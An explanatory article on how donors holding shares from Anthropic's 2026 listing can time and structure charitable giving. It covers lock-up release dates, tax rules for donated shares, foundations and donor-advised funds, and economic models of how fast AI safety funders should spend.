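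### When Anthropic's shareholders can sell

The lock-up ends in stages. The amounts in this table are maximums from the final prospectus, as listed in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The last two rows give the outer limits reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

| Date | Shares that become eligible for sale |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million, belonging to current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the co-founders |
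| 15 December | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January | 353 million |
| 2 February | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |
| 17 May, or sooner after first-quarter results | The rest of most holders' shares |
| 18 November, or sooner after third-quarter results | The rest of the co-founders' shares (some are eligible around May) |

An individual shareholder may be able to sell much less than these totals suggest. The first-day release was capped at 10% of the group's locked-up securities (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market*, 2026). If the cap applied evenly, an employee with 100,000 shares could have sold about 10,000. The later releases also include Class N shares, a non-voting type held mainly by strategic business partners (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026),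 which means much of the money from those releases will never go to charity.

Lock-ups often let insiders give shares away early if the recipient accepts the same restrictions. Anthropic's terms seem stricter, because Pollard reports a wait until spring for gifts as well as sales.

By 2 February, the releases could raise the number of tradable shares from 1.13 billion to about 2.75 billion. MarketWatch warned on 20 November that this supply might push the price down. SpaceX's first release more than doubled the number of its publicly traded shares, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Shares that employees of the chip company Cerebras kept after its listing fell sharply within six months, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. But buyers also know the release dates, and Anthropic's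 price rose by more than 40% in the two weeks after MarketWatch's warning. A funder who sells a fixed fraction at each release doesn't have to guess how the releases will affect the price.

Even once their shares are free to sell, insiders can't trade on important information that the public lacks, so many companies let staff sell only in a window of a few weeks after each quarter's results. A shareholder can sell outside these windows through a plan under Rule 10b5-1 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which sets the dates, amounts and prices of sales in advance. An ordinary employee who adopts a plan on 7 December can start selling under it on 6 January if the lock-up allows it, but a director or officer has to wait until at least 7 March.

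Anthropic considered making these plans compulsory for all staff, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*, but it wasn't known whether the company had decided. A plan also helps donors who doubt their own resolve by making it harder to put off selling whenever the price is rising.

SEC Rule 144 also limits how much executives, directors and others with control over a company can sell. In any three months, each may sell up to 1% of the share class or the average weekly trading volume, whichever is greater. For Anthropic, 1% is about 77 million shares, worth nearly $10 billion, so the limit will rarely delay a grant. Other shareholders who have owned their shares for a year don't have to meet any of Rule 144's conditions, as Cooley's *shares eligible for future sale* explains.

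### Foundation or donor-advised fund

A donor who isn't ready to choose charities can give the shares to a private foundation or a donor-advised fund. Either gift is irrevocable, but the two have different rules afterwards.

| | Private foundation | Donor-advised fund |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum payout | About 5% of assets a year | None |
| Tax on investment gains | 1.39% | None |
| Most that a donor of long-held shares can deduct in a year | 20% of income | 30% of income |
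| Who decides on investments | The foundation's board | The charity that runs the fund |

The 5% rule comes from section 4942 of the Internal Revenue Code. A foundation has until the end of the following year to pay, and grants and reasonable running costs both count. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) taxes any shortfall at 30%. The hypothetical foundation with $1 billion has to pay out about $50 million a year, and already gives $80 million. The rule is harder to meet for a foundation whose wealth is mostly in locked-up shares. If the shares double in value, so does the required payout, but the foundation can't yet sell any to raise the cash.

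Donor-advised funds have no such minimum, and Canelakes points out that shares given to them may take even longer to reach working charities. The organisations that run these funds usually sell donated shares soon after receiving them. That suits a donor who wants to diversify, but a donor who wants to keep a mission hedge needs a fund that allows it, or a foundation.

Section 4943 limits how much of a business either vehicle can own. The usual maximum is 20% of the voting stock, including what the donors own themselves, but a holding of up to 2% of the company is exempt. Few donors could reach 2% of Anthropic, which is worth about $34 billion. The co-founders could, because their pledge covers roughly 10% of the company's shares. An LLC they jointly own also has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. If they put all the pledged shares in one joint foundation, it might have to sell most of them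 within five years. If they split the shares equally among seven independent foundations, each would hold about 1.4% of the company and could keep its shares.

Section 4944 taxes a foundation on investments that jeopardise its charitable purpose, at 10% of the amount invested for each year it holds them. Managers who knowingly approve such an investment can also owe tax. The tax can apply to shares and options that the foundation buys, but not to shares that a donor gave it. Treasury regulations single out calls, puts, short selling and borrowing to invest for close scrutiny. A foundation that wants to use call options as a mission hedge should therefore record why they suit its portfolio before it buys them.

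Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is an LLC that the company owns, which makes it easier to switch between forms of giving, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). An LLC has no minimum payout and can pay individuals directly. However, an individual who sets one up gets no tax deduction until the money reaches a charity.

A private foundation can't earmark grants for lobbying, so donors who want to campaign for AI laws can instead give shares to a social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4). They get no deduction, but they owe no tax on the gain.

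### Give the shares or sell them first

Suppose a donor paid $100,000 for AI shares several years ago, and they are now worth $1 million. The donor also has $5 million of other income and wants to donate the shares' full value. At this income, the federal tax on a long-term gain is 23.8% (20% plus a 3.8% tax on investment income). Starting this year, donors can deduct only the part of their gifts above 0.5% of their income, and each deducted dollar saves at most 35 cents in tax.

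| | Sell, then give the cash | Give the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on the gain | $214,000 | $0 |
| Amount the charity receives | $786,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Income tax saved by the deduction | $265,000 | $341,000 |

If the donor gives the shares instead of selling them and donating the after-tax proceeds, the charity gets 27% more and the donor's tax bill is lower. State tax would usually widen the gap. A public charity can sell the shares at once without paying tax. However, the donor has to make the gift before agreeing to a sale, because otherwise the IRS can tax the donor as the seller.

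The advantage disappears for shares with little gain. Many employees receive shares as pay and owe income tax on their full value when they receive them, so only later growth counts as a gain. Shares owned for a year or less are also poor gifts, because the donor can't deduct that growth. An employee who received shares at $83 in November and gives them away at $126 in May can deduct only $83 for each. If the price has fallen below what the donor paid, the donor does better to sell, claim the loss and give the cash.

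For very large gifts, the deduction matters less than the tax avoided on the gain. A donor who earns $1 million a year and gives $20 million of shares to a donor-advised fund can deduct $300,000 in the first year and the same amount in each of the next five, for a total of about $1.8 million. The rest of the deduction then expires. Donors can therefore deduct more if they give in a year when other share sales have made their income unusually high.

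Tax matters far less once a foundation owns the shares, so it doesn't justify selling them slowly. If the hypothetical foundation sold $400 million of AI shares, it would owe at most $5.6 million, even if the shares had originally cost nothing. An individual could owe $95 million on the same sale.

A donor who wants to keep the same AI exposure can give away old shares and use spare cash to buy new ones. The new shares start with no untaxed gain, so selling them later will incur less tax.

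### Protection for shares that the owner can't sell

Lock-up agreements and company policies often forbid hedging as well as selling. The contracts below are therefore mostly useful after a lock-up ends, for owners who would owe a lot of tax if they sold.

A *collar* combines two options. The owner buys the right to sell their shares below the current price, and pays for it by selling someone else the right to buy them above the current price. For a share worth $100, with a volatility of 60% and an interest rate of 4.8%, a one-year right to sell at $80 costs about $11 under the standard formula. Selling a one-year right to buy at $156 would raise the same amount. The owner would then end the year with between $80 and $156 a share, whatever happened to the share price. Banks charge for arranging a collar, so the upper limit would be lower in practice.

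If the two prices are too close together, section 1259 treats the collar as a sale and the tax is due immediately. A collar also gives up the gains from very fast AI progress, which a mission hedge would aim to capture. A funder may accept that loss if they think safety money would come too late in such a world.

With a *prepaid forward*, a bank pays cash now for shares that the owner delivers later, and the number of shares depends on their price at the end of the contract. With the same $80 and $156 limits, the bank would pay up to about $76 today (the present value of $80) for each $100 share. In Revenue Ruling 2003-7, the IRS accepted that a properly designed forward isn't a sale until the owner delivers the shares.

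This lets a donor fund charities before selling, but the donor still owes the tax at the end. Someone who pledged $10 million of shares and gave away all of the $7.6 million advance could later owe about $1.8 million, with no shares left to sell to cover it.

An *exchange fund* pools shares from many owners and gives each owner a stake in the pool. Members don't owe tax when they join, but they usually have to stay for seven years to leave with a diversified portfolio, which is a long wait for a donor who expects advanced AI sooner. To qualify for this tax treatment, the fund normally keeps at least 20% of its money in assets such as property. The fund may also refuse more shares in a popular company, and if most of its members come from the technology industry, joining won't reduce AI exposure much. Donors who already plan to give their shares away can avoid the tax more simply by giving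 them now.

### Whether trustees may keep a mission hedge

Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, which covers most charitable endowments. The Act requires a charity to diversify its investments unless it reasonably decides that, because of special circumstances, staying concentrated would serve its purposes better. The charity must also decide within a reasonable time whether to keep donated property. So trustees can't keep donated AI shares by default, even though the shares are exempt from the federal tax on jeopardising investments.

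The act leaves room for mission hedging. Trustees must consider, among other factors, an asset's special relationship or value to the charity's purposes. In Notice 2015-62, the IRS also accepts that foundation managers may consider how an investment relates to their charitable mission, and needn't always choose the highest return. But the notice is mainly about investments that do good directly. A mission hedge instead provides money when there is more good to do, and no court seems to have decided whether that counts.

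The argument for a modest hedge looks sound. Trustees could write down why they expect a dollar to do more good if AI advances quickly, how they sized the hedge and what would make them change it. If they kept to the 11% to 17% of wealth that the sizing formula gave and spread the rest widely, they could reasonably say they had diversified.

Keeping 80% of a foundation in AI shares is much harder to defend, because the formula itself implies selling. In *Matter of Janes* (1997), New York's highest court held a bank liable for losses after the bank kept 71% of an estate's share portfolio in Kodak. A donor can use the terms of the gift to let trustees keep the shares. This gives the trustees more legal protection but doesn't make the charity's grants any safer in a crash.

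### Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer

Moskovitz and Tuna gave up any personal profit from Anthropic long before the listing. They moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025, according to the New York Times article that Jacobine excerpts. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name the nonprofit.

Because the couple gave the shares early, any growth since then belongs to the nonprofit, and they would owe no tax when it sold the shares. But they may have given up a larger deduction. A donor who gives unlisted shares to a private foundation can usually deduct only what the shares originally cost, while one who gives them to a public charity may be able to deduct their full appraised value. Once the shares are listed, donors can usually deduct the market price for either kind of gift.

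Outsiders don't know the nonprofit's identity or legal form, so they can't tell whether it is subject to the 5% payout rule or how soon it will sell shares to pay for grants.

### Pledges, balances and money to spend

The most common mistake is to count a pledge as money that charities can use. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's S-1 describes the co-founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that nothing binds them on timing, amounts or recipients. The estimated value of Anthropic's other charitable commitments has changed with the share price, without charities receiving any more money. The estimate was $156 billion at about $95 a share and $144 billion by 23 November, and it would be about $207 billion at the 4 December price.

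Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the Public Benefit Fund for each 50% rise in value above a baseline. If the baseline is the $83 offering price, as TechCrunch reported, the first 50% rise came at about $124.50, which the shares have now passed. But the board doesn't have to act, and the company hasn't announced when the fund will start paying out.

Donors can make a similar mistake with shares they intend to give. Suppose someone promises a charity $10 million from locked-up shares and sets aside about 79,000 of them, which is enough at $126 a share. If the price fell back to November's low of $73.85, the donor would need about 135,000 shares to keep the promise. The 79,000 set aside would be worth less than $6 million, and the charity might already have hired people expecting the full amount. A charity is safer hiring only against cash it has received, or against a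 promise the donor could still keep if the share price halved.

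## Working out how fast to spend

A foundation has to divide the money it is free to give away between this year and later years. The simplest version of the problem has two periods. A funder with wealth W gives c₁ now and invests the rest at a gross return R, so each dollar it saves becomes R dollars. Later it gives everything it has left, c₂ = R × (W − c₁).

Let v₁ and v₂ be the impact per dollar now and later, measured at the same level of giving. Let p be the chance that money will still be useful later, and let η be the funder's risk aversion. The next dollar then does v₁/c₁^η of good if the funder gives it now. If the funder saves it, it does p × R × v₂/c₂^η on average. When one of these is larger than the other, the funder can do better by moving a dollar towards the larger one, so the best plan makes them equal. Rearranged, this is

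c₂/c₁ = (p × R × v₂/v₁)^(1/η).

Suppose η is 0.5, which means that doubling a year's giving cuts the good done by the next dollar by about 29%. Suppose also that savings earn 5% and there is an 85% chance that money will still be useful later. If later dollars do 0.6 times as much good as present ones, the product in brackets is 0.85 × 1.05 × 0.6, or about 0.54, and its square is 0.29. The funder should plan to give 29 cents later for every dollar it gives now. It must save about 27 cents today to have that 29 cents, so it gives 1/1.27 of its money now, or 79%. If later dollars do 1.2 times as much good, it gives only 48% now.

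The table shows the share to give now at other levels of risk aversion, with the same R and p.

| Good a later dollar does, relative to one now | Risk aversion 0.5 | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 79% | 66% | 59% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 54% | 53% |
| 1.2 | 48% | 50% | 50% |

The faster returns diminish, the closer the best plan comes to an even split. A small donor, whose gifts hardly affect the returns to anyone's work, has no reason to split. That donor should give everything now if p × R × v₂/v₁ is below 1, and wait if it is above 1.

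### What the terms mean for AI safety

For an AI safety funder, p depends mostly on the time left until transformative AI. After that, money might be useless because there has been a catastrophe, because nobody outside a few companies or governments can affect the outcome, or because the problem is solved. But a low p is a reason to give now only if there is something worth buying now. A reader of *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* asked Tallinn whether he had a plan for spending his money given his timelines. He had none, and said that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it wouldn't be obvious what to spend it on.

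Growth in other donors' giving lowers v₂, because those donors will have funded the best projects by the time the later money arrives. With η at 0.5, a 2.8-fold increase in other giving cuts the good a later dollar does to 0.6 times its present level. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports an estimate that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away 10% of these assets a year, they would give nearly $40 billion a year across all causes. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, scales this estimate down in stages, because some of the money will stay illiquid, some owners will give slowly and many will choose other causes.

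Growth in other funding can determine whether it is better to give now or later. Dickens (2020) compared several simple models in *Giving now vs. later for existential risk* and found that giving later looked better if no other funding arrived, while faster growth in other funding favoured giving now.

Research that builds on earlier research raises v₁. A grant that trains a researcher this year produces some results immediately, and that researcher can supervise others in three years. Coefficient Giving similarly argues in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that organisations need calendar time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

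Gan reaches the same conclusion about computing power inside an AI company. Safety knowledge reduces every later risk, so the earlier the company acquires it, the longer it protects the company. In the model, safety research therefore gets more computing power, relative to customers, at the start of the dangerous period than at the end, unless safety research becomes more productive very quickly. In some older models of economic growth, societies do the opposite and move resources towards safety as they get richer. One reason for the difference is that the danger in Gan's model ends when AI reaches its final level of capability, so there is no long future in which to spend more.

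Learning what works raises v₂ instead. A funder who waits will know which research approaches have failed and what the most dangerous AI systems look like. But some of that knowledge comes only from making grants and seeing what happens, so a funder who gives nothing learns less.

These effects can partly cancel out. Suppose giving by other funders grows by 50% a year, which reduces impact per dollar by 18% when η is 0.5, while better knowledge raises it by 10%. Together, these changes reduce impact per dollar by about 10% a year.

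### How timelines set the yearly rate

A real funder has more than two periods. If p, R, η and the yearly change in impact per dollar all stay constant, the same comparison applies between each year and the next, and the best plan is to give a fixed fraction of the remaining wealth every year:

yearly rate = 1 − (p × v₂/v₁)^(1/η) × R^(1/η − 1).

At a risk aversion of 1, the investment return doesn't affect how fast to spend. If impact per dollar is also constant, the funder should give away a fraction of its money each year equal to that year's chance that money stops being useful, so a funder who sees a 10% chance should give away 10%.

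The table converts timelines into spending rates. The first column is the number of years by which the funder thinks there is a 50% chance that money will have stopped being useful. The last column assumes a 5% return.

| Median years left | Yearly chance that money stops being useful | Rate at risk aversion 1 | Rate at risk aversion 1 if impact per dollar falls 10% a year | Rate at risk aversion 0.5 |
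|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21% | 21% | 29% | 34% |
| 7 | 9% | 9% | 18% | 14% |
| 12 | 6% | 6% | 15% | 6% |
| 20 | 3% | 3% | 13% | 2% |

The hypothetical foundation gives away 8% of its wealth a year. In the simplest case, with a risk aversion of 1 and constant impact per dollar, that rate would be right if the foundation had a median of about eight years left. If growth in other funding made each dollar 10% less useful every year, 8% would be much too slow, even with 20 years left.

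*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) uses a different method to decide how fast to empty a donor-advised fund. If Dickens knew when the "singularity" would make money irrelevant, Dickens would give equal amounts each year until then, as a compromise between the compounding benefits of early gifts and the better information behind later ones. If the date is equally likely to be five or ten years away, half the money is spread over five years and half over ten, so Dickens would give 15% of the starting wealth in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five.

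The formula gives much the same answer in this case. If investment returns are left out, it gives 13% and then 7% at a risk aversion of 1, or 16% and then 4% at 0.5.

With a full range of possible dates and a median of seven years, Dickens's method gives a spending rate of around 20% in the first year and less after that. This is about double the 9% in the table because Dickens averages the yearly rates that would suit each date, so a small chance of a very early date raises the result a lot. At a risk aversion of 1, the formula instead divides by the average number of years left, which is about ten in the table's seven-year row. A small chance of a very late date can therefore lower the rate considerably.

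The formula does more good with the money if its stated assumptions hold, but Dickens's rule gives more protection against running out of time with money unspent. Dickens also recommends recalculating before each donation, because every year without a singularity changes when one is likely to happen.

### The Cook and Corlouer model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) is the most detailed attempt to calculate a spending rate for AI safety. In its model, one funder controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder divides its spending between *research*, which includes technical knowledge and skilled researchers, and *influence*, which includes laws and relationships with AI companies.

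With their default inputs, the three quantities change each year as follows, where M is money, S is the stock of research, I is the stock of influence, and x_S and x_I are the spending on each:

- change in M = r × M − x_S − x_I
- change in S = x_S^0.3 − 0.03 × S
- change in I = x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 × c − 0.25 × I

The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 on spending represent diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research spending produces 23% more research, and doubling spending on influence produces 15% more influence. These exponents correspond to risk aversions of 0.7 and 0.8 in the two-period formula. Research loses 3% of its value a year as it goes out of date, while influence loses half its value in less than three years. The factor c falls as more people compete to influence AI, until influence costs 50 times as much as in 2015.

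In the model, research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. As preparedness increases, the chance that AGI goes well follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The model calculates which spending schedule gives the highest chance of success, averaged over possible AGI arrival dates and discounted by 2% a year for other catastrophes.

Cook and Corlouer assumed that the funder started with $4 billion and that its money grew by 20% a year at first and 8.5% a year in the long run. In their easy, medium and hard cases, AGI would have a 25%, 10% and 4% chance, respectively, of going well if it arrived immediately. The table shows the average share of its money that the funder should spend each year until 2030, with ranges where their text gives more than one figure.

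| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median AGI date 2040 | Median AGI date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Donors were spending an estimated 3% at most. In the medium case, the best schedule did 15% better than spending a constant 4% a year with a 2040 median, and 39% better with a 2030 median. In the hard case with a 2050 median, it did less than 2% better.

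The hard case is the most sensitive to timelines because the curve is S-shaped. A funder on the flat lower part of the curve gets little from spending steadily. If it has decades, it can save until it can afford to reach the steep part. If AGI will probably arrive within eight years, it doesn't have time to save and has to spend quickly, hoping the money still helps.

Because of the S-shape, a richer funder should also spend a larger fraction of its money, unlike in the two-period formula. With ten times as much money, the funder can go straight to the steep part of the curve, and the model's discounted chance of success rises from 32% to 67%. With half the original amount, the chance falls to 22%.

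A higher discount rate also raises the spending rate, as do returns that diminish more slowly. Slower growth in the funder's money lowers the rate, but it stays above actual spending. A "fire alarm" is a short period before AGI in which funders know that it is coming and can spend some of their remaining money. Allowing for one raised spending before the alarm, which is surprising because we might expect it to favour saving.

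The recommended 5% to 35% depends on around 40 inputs that nobody could measure, and Cook reports spending as little as five minutes on some of the estimates. In November 2022, Cook varied nearly all of the inputs at random and looked for a simple rule that did well across the results. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best was about 8% before then and 6% afterwards. These figures came from few random samples, but they are a better guide for a funder who is unsure of the inputs than any single cell of the table. They were still higher than what donors were spending, but by much less than the recommended range suggests.

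The fire alarm needs particular caution because Philip Trammell, an economist who studies the timing of philanthropy, found a flaw in how the model values spending after an alarm. Cook acknowledged that the results had not been recalculated with a corrected version. The main table leaves the alarm out, but the randomised results include it.

An alternative version of the model supports saving for longer. It separates things that grow, such as skills and trust, from direct work that quickly loses its value, such as adding safety features to current AI systems. In this version, donors should convert only 5% to 10% of their capacity into direct work each year if the median is 2030, and up to about 3% if it is later. The rest need not stay in shares, since training people also counts as building capacity. A funder could spend money quickly on training while saving its political favours for later.

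Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is how it treats outside research. If universities and AI companies will do most of the safety research anyway, a donor's schedule matters much less. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI, and that returns diminish at the same rate every year even if the field grows.

### How forecasts and funding have moved

The model appeared 18 days before FTX filed for bankruptcy. It estimated all the wealth in effective altruism at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, so more than half soon disappeared. Funding has since recovered, and expectations about AGI have changed even more.

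In October 2022, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was 2040, then 18 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review published in April, finds that several independent methods now give earlier dates and that the gap between optimistic and pessimistic forecasts has narrowed. Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI by 2029 or sooner. A funder whose median forecast is seven years away today is in roughly the same position as a funder in 2022 whose median was 2030, for whom Cook and Corlouer recommended spending 25% to 35% a year.

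Donors have already sped up their spending. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion this year. Its reasons include shorter timelines and the need to prepare organisations for a wave of new money.

Whether this is fast enough depends on how much money there is. One billion dollars would be 25% of the $4 billion in the 2022 model. But if a tenth of what Anthropic's co-founders have pledged eventually goes to AI safety, and other donors have set aside a few billion more, the total is around $20 billion, of which $1 billion is 5%. Much of that money can't be spent yet, so a funder with cash today may need to spend a far larger fraction of its wealth than donors as a group.

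### The case for patience

The opposite advice, to invest now and give later, has a long history in the economics of giving. At 5% a year, $1 million grows to about $131 million in a century, and later donors will know more about how to use it. *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) presents Trammell's argument that these benefits outweigh the risk that the investments fail or that society's values change.

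A funder that cares as much about good done in 2126 as about good done today should discount later money only for the chance that it will be useless. If the funder puts that chance at 0.1% a year, has a risk aversion of 1 and expects impact per dollar to stay constant, it should give away 0.1% of its wealth a year.

Trammell's most distinctive argument, in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), is that the right pace for a patient funder depends on how fast other donors to the same causes spend. If the others are impatient, they fund the best current projects now and will have little left later, so the patient funder does more good by saving until their money runs down. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), Trammell finds that in the simplest settings, the more patient funders spend nothing early on and the less patient ones spend nothing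 later. A patient funder gains more from waiting when it holds a smaller share of the money, and in extreme cases it might invest for centuries.

This argument is much weaker if the critical period for AI is near. With a median of seven years left, the chance each year that money will still be useful is about 91%, and 0.91 × 1.05 is about 0.95. A small donor who waits a year therefore loses about 5%, unless impact per dollar rises by at least that much. Trammell's reasoning about other donors also favours giving now, because in this case their money will arrive later. Anthropic's staff have to wait until their lock-up ends, so a funder with cash can leave the later years to them.

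*A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that we have no simple model or empirical finding that shows how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

### Saving for the intelligence explosion

A newer argument for saving applies even if the critical period is near. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that a donor who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly earn 10 to 100 times their money by investing in AI. They see AGI as the start of the best period for giving, rather than a deadline for it, because AI labour would let organisations grow without hiring. On this view, R is very high, v₂ is higher than v₁, and p hardly falls when AGI arrives.

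*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), from the charitable funding platform Manifund, argues that large donors should spend 30% to 50% of their money before the end of 2029. MacAskill had estimated 5% in a draft. Manifund points out that other donors who expect rapid AI progress also own AI shares. If one donor's money grows tenfold, so does theirs, and many new donors will have arrived by then.

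In the formula, this disagreement depends on how p × R compares with F^η, where F is the factor by which other donors' yearly giving grows. If nothing else changes the value of a grant, a small donor gains by waiting only if p × R is greater. With a tenfold return (R = 10) and p at 0.85, waiting is better until F reaches 8.5 if risk aversion (η) is 1, or about 72 if it is 0.5.

Manifund's example strongly favors giving now because other giving rises from about $1 billion a year to $1 trillion, but that is far more money than AI safety is likely to receive. Suppose the new donors would give $40 billion a year across all causes at today's prices, their wealth grows tenfold, and 5% of their giving goes to AI safety. AI safety would then receive $20 billion a year from them, about 20 times what Coefficient Giving alone spends on it now. If F is 20, the donor should give now if risk aversion is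 1 and wait if it is 0.5.

A tenfold return is also a lot to assume. In comments on Dickens's 2026 model, a reader suggested that funds betting on rapid AI progress might earn 50% to 100% a year, because they had done so recently. Dickens, who usually assumes 5% after inflation, replied that shares with very high returns over three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards. If savings only double while F is 20, giving now is better at either level of risk aversion.

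The two sides also disagree about p. Comments on the forum version of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* quote the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that later money will do far less good because humanity will either have already lost or be winning, with abundant funding. One commenter suggests that MacAskill disagrees because he thinks futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are. If so, money could still do a great deal after the danger of extinction has passed. A donor who only wants to prevent a catastrophe has less reason to save than one who also wants to shape what follows. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an earlier timing model, similarly creates a reason to save by valuing any money left over after AGI.

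Forethought and Manifund agree more than their percentages suggest. MacAskill thinks that spending now to make later giving more effective will often be the best option. Manifund replies that ordinary grants mostly do this already, since they give new organisations time to grow and funders time to learn. MacAskill worries that his argument for waiting may fail if good philanthropy depends on slow, real-world learning that AI labour can't speed up. Forethought also considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors. These points support an early budget larger than 5% over three years, at least for grants that build organisations.

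### High share prices and uncertain returns

The formula doesn't include the share price. The price can change the answer only by changing how wealthy the funder and other donors are, or what return they can expect on the money they keep.

If AI shares rise by 50%, the hypothetical foundation's wealth rises from $1 billion to $1.4 billion, and its grants, at the same 8% a year, rise from $80 million to $112 million. The percentage stays the same unless the foundation's chance of success is S-shaped, as in Cook and Corlouer's model, in which case it may rise too. If the shares rose because AI is advancing faster, the trustees should also lower p, but the evidence of faster progress would justify that even if the share price hadn't moved.

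Suppose the trustees think AI shares are overpriced and will lose 20% next year. They can sell the shares and buy bonds, in which case R is the return on the bonds. The forecast affects the timing of their grants only if they keep the shares, and its effect then depends on their risk aversion. In the two-period example with constant impact per dollar, replacing a 5% gain with a 20% loss raises the fraction of their money they should give now from 57% to 63% at a risk aversion of 0.5. It changes nothing at a risk aversion of 1, and lowers the fraction from 53% to 49% at 2. A poor return makes saving less rewarding, but it also leaves less for later grants, and a funder whose grants have rapidly diminishing returns has to save more to make up for that.

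When returns are uncertain, the formula becomes

(W − c₁)/c₁ = (p × E[v₂ × R^(1−η)] / v₁)^(1/η),

where E is again an average over outcomes. The AI shares in the earlier examples, which either gain 50% or lose 30%, return 10% on average, but at a risk aversion of 0.5 a funder should save as if they paid a guaranteed 6.2%. At a risk aversion of 2, the uncertainty is instead a reason to save more, as protection against a bad year. Both effects are small here, changing the share to give now by less than two percentage points.

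The link between returns and impact per dollar matters more. At a risk aversion of 0.5, the funder should give 57% now if the two are unrelated. Suppose instead that a later dollar does as much good on average as a dollar today, but three times as much when AI shares rise as when they fall. The figure then drops to 52%. If the reverse is true, it rises to 61%. So a funder whose AI shares are a good mission hedge should give a little more slowly, and one whose wealth will disappear when charities need it should give faster.

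A very large possible gain can lead a funder to save too much. In the discussion of *USD1 billion is not enough*, which concerns how quickly the OpenAI Foundation should give away its wealth, a commenter suggests that many charities would rather have $10,000 in six years than $100 today. That comparison assumes the hundredfold gain is certain. Suppose instead that it has a 5% chance of happening and the shares otherwise become worthless, so the average return is fivefold. With p at 0.85, constant impact per dollar and a risk aversion of 0.5, a funder sure of a fivefold return would give away only 22% now, but the same funder facing this gamble should give away 85%. If it can sell the shares, it should do so before deciding how much to save.

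## Making grants early while AI valuations are high

Some donors want to give early because they expect AI wealth to last. They reason that charities will soon have far more money, so a dollar does more good now, while money is still scarce. Others expect AI shares to crash and want to turn them into grants first. These arguments rest on opposite forecasts, so together they don't make the case for giving early twice as strong, and evidence for one forecast weakens the argument that depends on the other.

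### Kaufman's argument that money will be plentiful

In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman (2025) explained why a small donor might want to give before money from Anthropic employees arrives. He usually gives away half his income. In December 2025 he was considering giving some of his savings too, because many Anthropic employees shared his outlook on charity and might soon be rich.

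Suppose a funder has $200,000 to give to a charity that will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. Giving it all now would bring the charity's budgets to $1.2 million and $10 million, while giving half each year would bring them to $1.1 million and $10.1 million. The second $100,000 would therefore add 9% to this year's budget or 1% to next year's. With a risk aversion of 1, it would do almost nine times as much good this year, so it would have to grow about ninefold in a year before waiting was better. With a risk aversion of 0.5, it would have to triple.

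A charity also can't easily grow its budget from $1 million to $10 million in a year. If it can hire managers in advance, it will use the larger budget better. Kaufman had learned from his own project how long this takes, so he thought grants that prepare an organisation for growth were especially valuable. He also regretted not giving more to the careers charity 80,000 Hours before Coefficient Giving began funding it.

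He admitted that Anthropic could fail, its listing could take a long time, or its employees could prefer other causes. The first two worries have faded. Anthropic listed about seven months before the median date in a forecast he cited, at five times the $300 billion valuation in his post. It is still unclear which causes its employees will fund.

Readers of the post disagreed about how much money employees would give. One guessed that sympathetic employees owned $20 billion of shares, that three-quarters of these employees would keep their word, and that those who did would give half of their shares. The resulting $7.5 billion would, over 20 years, roughly double what effective altruists were giving. Another thought the total would be only $250 million to $1 billion, because people who take well-paid jobs in order to donate typically give about 5% of their income. A third replied that employees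 had probably set aside more than $1 billion already. Anthropic used to let new staff pledge up to half of their shares to charity and added three shares for each one pledged.

If the employees' holdings grew fivefold by the listing, as Anthropic's valuation did, the optimist's total rose to $37.5 billion and the sceptic's to between $1.25 billion and $5 billion. Even the sceptic's forecast is therefore now large for a field that was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The growth hasn't settled the readers' disagreement about how much of their wealth people give away once they have it.

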